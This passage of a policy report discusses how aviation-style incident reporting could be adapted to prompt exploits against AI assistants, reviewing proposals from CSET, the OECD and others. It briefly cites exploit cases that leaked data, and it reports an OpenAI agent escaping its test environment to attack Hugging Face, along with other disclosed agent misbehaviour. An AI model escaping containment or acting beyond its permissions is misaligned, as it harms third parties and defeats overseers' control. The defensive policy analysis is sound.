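NASA was as independent of the railroads as of the airlines, so a trusted recipient isn't enough to make people report. This matters for AI because most schemes developers have joined so far are voluntary, including the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement.

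### Proposals for AI

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining three kinds of reporting. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Applied to prompt exploits, the three kinds might work like this:

| Kind of reporting | Who would report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Companies that the law covers | The assistant's developer reports that an attacker took forty documents from a law firm |
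| Voluntary | People and groups with relevant knowledge, following published guidelines | A researcher reports the hidden email after testing it with invented documents |
| Citizen | The public, journalists and watchdogs | A shop's customer reports that its chatbot gave her a stranger's address |

Dixon and Frase propose that one authority set minimum requirements for all three kinds of reporting and that other bodies adapt them to their own fields. They argue that each kind leaves gaps on its own. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, much as the NTSB investigates crashes. In January 2025, CSET followed up with a template for the mandatory reports.

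The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a more gradual approach in June 2024. It wanted the British government to begin by reporting AI failures in its own public services, to ask regulators where the worst gaps were, and to give the technology department the staff to monitor and investigate incidents. Beginning with public services is practical because the government can order its own departments to report and doesn't need companies to volunteer. But most of the leaks researchers have published were in commercial products.

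In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Longpre and colleagues counted 29 fields in it, seven of them compulsory. A shared form would let countries compare their figures, which they can't easily do now because existing databases use different lists of harms. The framework doesn't settle who may read a working exploit or who has to warn the companies affected.

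The American think tank FAS published a proposal for a voluntary reporting hub run by the federal government and modelled on the government's cybersecurity work. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, the AI-ISAC, to share information about threats to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House cyber office are responsible for setting it up.

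### What exists in late 2026

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public record of AI failures. It opened to the public in November 2020 and by September 2023 held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents. Members of the public send in news stories, which staff and volunteer editors check and classify. This process can record a chatbot that gives bad diet advice to thousands of people, but not leaks that companies repair quietly. Wei and Heim also point out that most of the main contributors come from civil society, so the database lacks the technical detail that only companies have. The OECD's monitor, which searches the news automatically, has the same weakness.

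The government's AI-ISAC seems not to have opened. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported in February that officials and companies were still discussing it and that the official in charge knew of no completion date. Nobody appears to have announced a launch since. A separate, private body with the same name started in Florida in October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). Gold Eagle, the government clearinghouse that did open, deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software.

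On 4 August 2026 an industry alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, warn affected organisations promptly and analyse the causes together, with no single company controlling the findings. The alliance has asked for outside help with the details. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes accounts of AI agents that tested a boundary and failed to get past it.

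Some developers now publish accounts of their own incidents. CNA's report describes how an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The agents in these cases misbehaved without an attacker, but the disclosures show that a company can report failures publicly before a law requires it. However, the company chooses which cases to publish and when.

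On 12 November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for how AI developers should report safety incidents. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 countries will sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* includes among its aims that developers should be open about risks and "quick to report incidents". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump, by contrast, has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The British announcement doesn't set a deadline or define an incident, so it's too early to tell whether a leak caused by a prompt exploit would count.

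### Which parts of aviation reporting would work for prompt exploits

Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS is the right model for AI. Developers compete fiercely and don't like to share technical information. Their products cause harm in many different industries, and their staff have almost no unions of the kind that help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. Wei and Heim also leave attacks on AI systems out of their study, so their findings apply more directly to a chatbot that leaks by accident than to one that an attacker has tricked. For prompt exploits, the features of the aviation systems seem to fare as follows:

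| Feature | Would it work for prompt exploits? |
|---|---|
| A receiver that can't punish anyone | Yes |
| Removing names | Yes, but as an option, and the working prompt has to come out too |
| Immunity from penalties | For staff who report their own mistakes; outside finders need something else |
| A 10-day limit | Yes, if it starts when the finder realises what she has found |
| Alerts to whoever can fix the hazard | Yes, but several companies may need them |
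| A public database of reports | Only after a fix, and with less detail |
| Independent investigation of accidents | Yes, if developers keep the records |

A report of a prompt exploit may give an attacker everything needed to use it, whereas a pilot's report of misreading a taxiway sign doesn't help a hijacker. An organization that receives reports of AI exploits should therefore send the details only to companies that can act on them, and publish a summary once those companies have blocked the exploit.

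NASA protects reporters by destroying the original reports. An organization receiving AI exploit reports couldn't do that immediately, because engineers need the exact prompt to test a repair. It could delete its own copy once the affected developers had received theirs and confirmed a fix, which would leave less for a hacker to steal.

**Immunity.** The FAA's immunity rule is designed for people who report their own accidental mistakes. The researcher with the hidden email attacked the assistant on purpose, so she would fail the first of the four conditions. The FAA can waive only its own penalties. Similarly, a government agency that received AI reports couldn't stop a company from closing her account or suing her unless a law gave it that power, so she needs a safe harbour granted by the company or by law.

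Other people, like the pilot, would be reporting their own mistakes. An engineer may realise that he forgot to remove an expired domain from the list of sites an assistant can contact, or a law firm's IT manager may discover that she gave the assistant access to every client's files. They know about weaknesses that an outsider might take months to find. But neither has a licence that a regulator could suspend, and they fear their employer instead. Any promise of immunity would therefore have to bind the employer, and judging by the railway system, few employers may volunteer. A law that protected such reports would not depend on employers volunteering.

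Outsiders can still use the rest of the system. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS*, a page for drone operators, invites reports from anyone, "including bystanders". The shop's customer is a bystander, and she may want to stay anonymous. Professional finders often want credit or a reward, so an organization that receives AI reports should let people choose whether to be named.

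An airport's layout changes little from month to month, so a report about a confusing sign is still useful after analysts have studied it for a week. A prompt exploit, however, may stop working within days because the developer has changed the model. The organization that receives the report would therefore need to record the time and model version of each attempt and run the prompt again before sending an alert.

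The design faults behind the exploits last much longer than the prompts. Leaking data one letter at a time, for example, worked on ChatGPT and later on Claude. If analysts sorted old reports by how the data got out, a company designing a new assistant could look up how others had leaked data, even after the original prompts had all stopped working.

The FAA's 10-day limit encourages people to report while the details are fresh. Early reporting matters even more for AI, because the developer may delete the logs and other people may find the same exploit. But it can take a while to establish that strange output is real personal data, and a strict limit would be unfair to someone who hadn't yet worked that out. The FAA's rule lets the 10 days run from when the person knew or should have known of the violation.

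NASA can have two people read every report because the reports are written by people, who take about half an hour on each. AI agents could produce thousands of plausible exploit reports in that time. But the recipient of an AI exploit report can test it, whereas NASA generally can't test a pilot's memory of a flight. The recipient could run each prompt several hundred times on an account filled with invented data before a person reviewed the report.

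An independent investigator would be most useful after a real leak, when the developer holds the evidence and has a reason to play down the leak. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, and investigators rely on their data. A general office assistant is usually under no comparable legal requirement, so the record of an attack may be gone before anyone asks for it. Keeping every conversation for years would create a new store of private data that could leak. Developers could instead keep records of the assistant's actions, such as which files it opened and which outside addresses it contacted, for longer than the text of its conversations.
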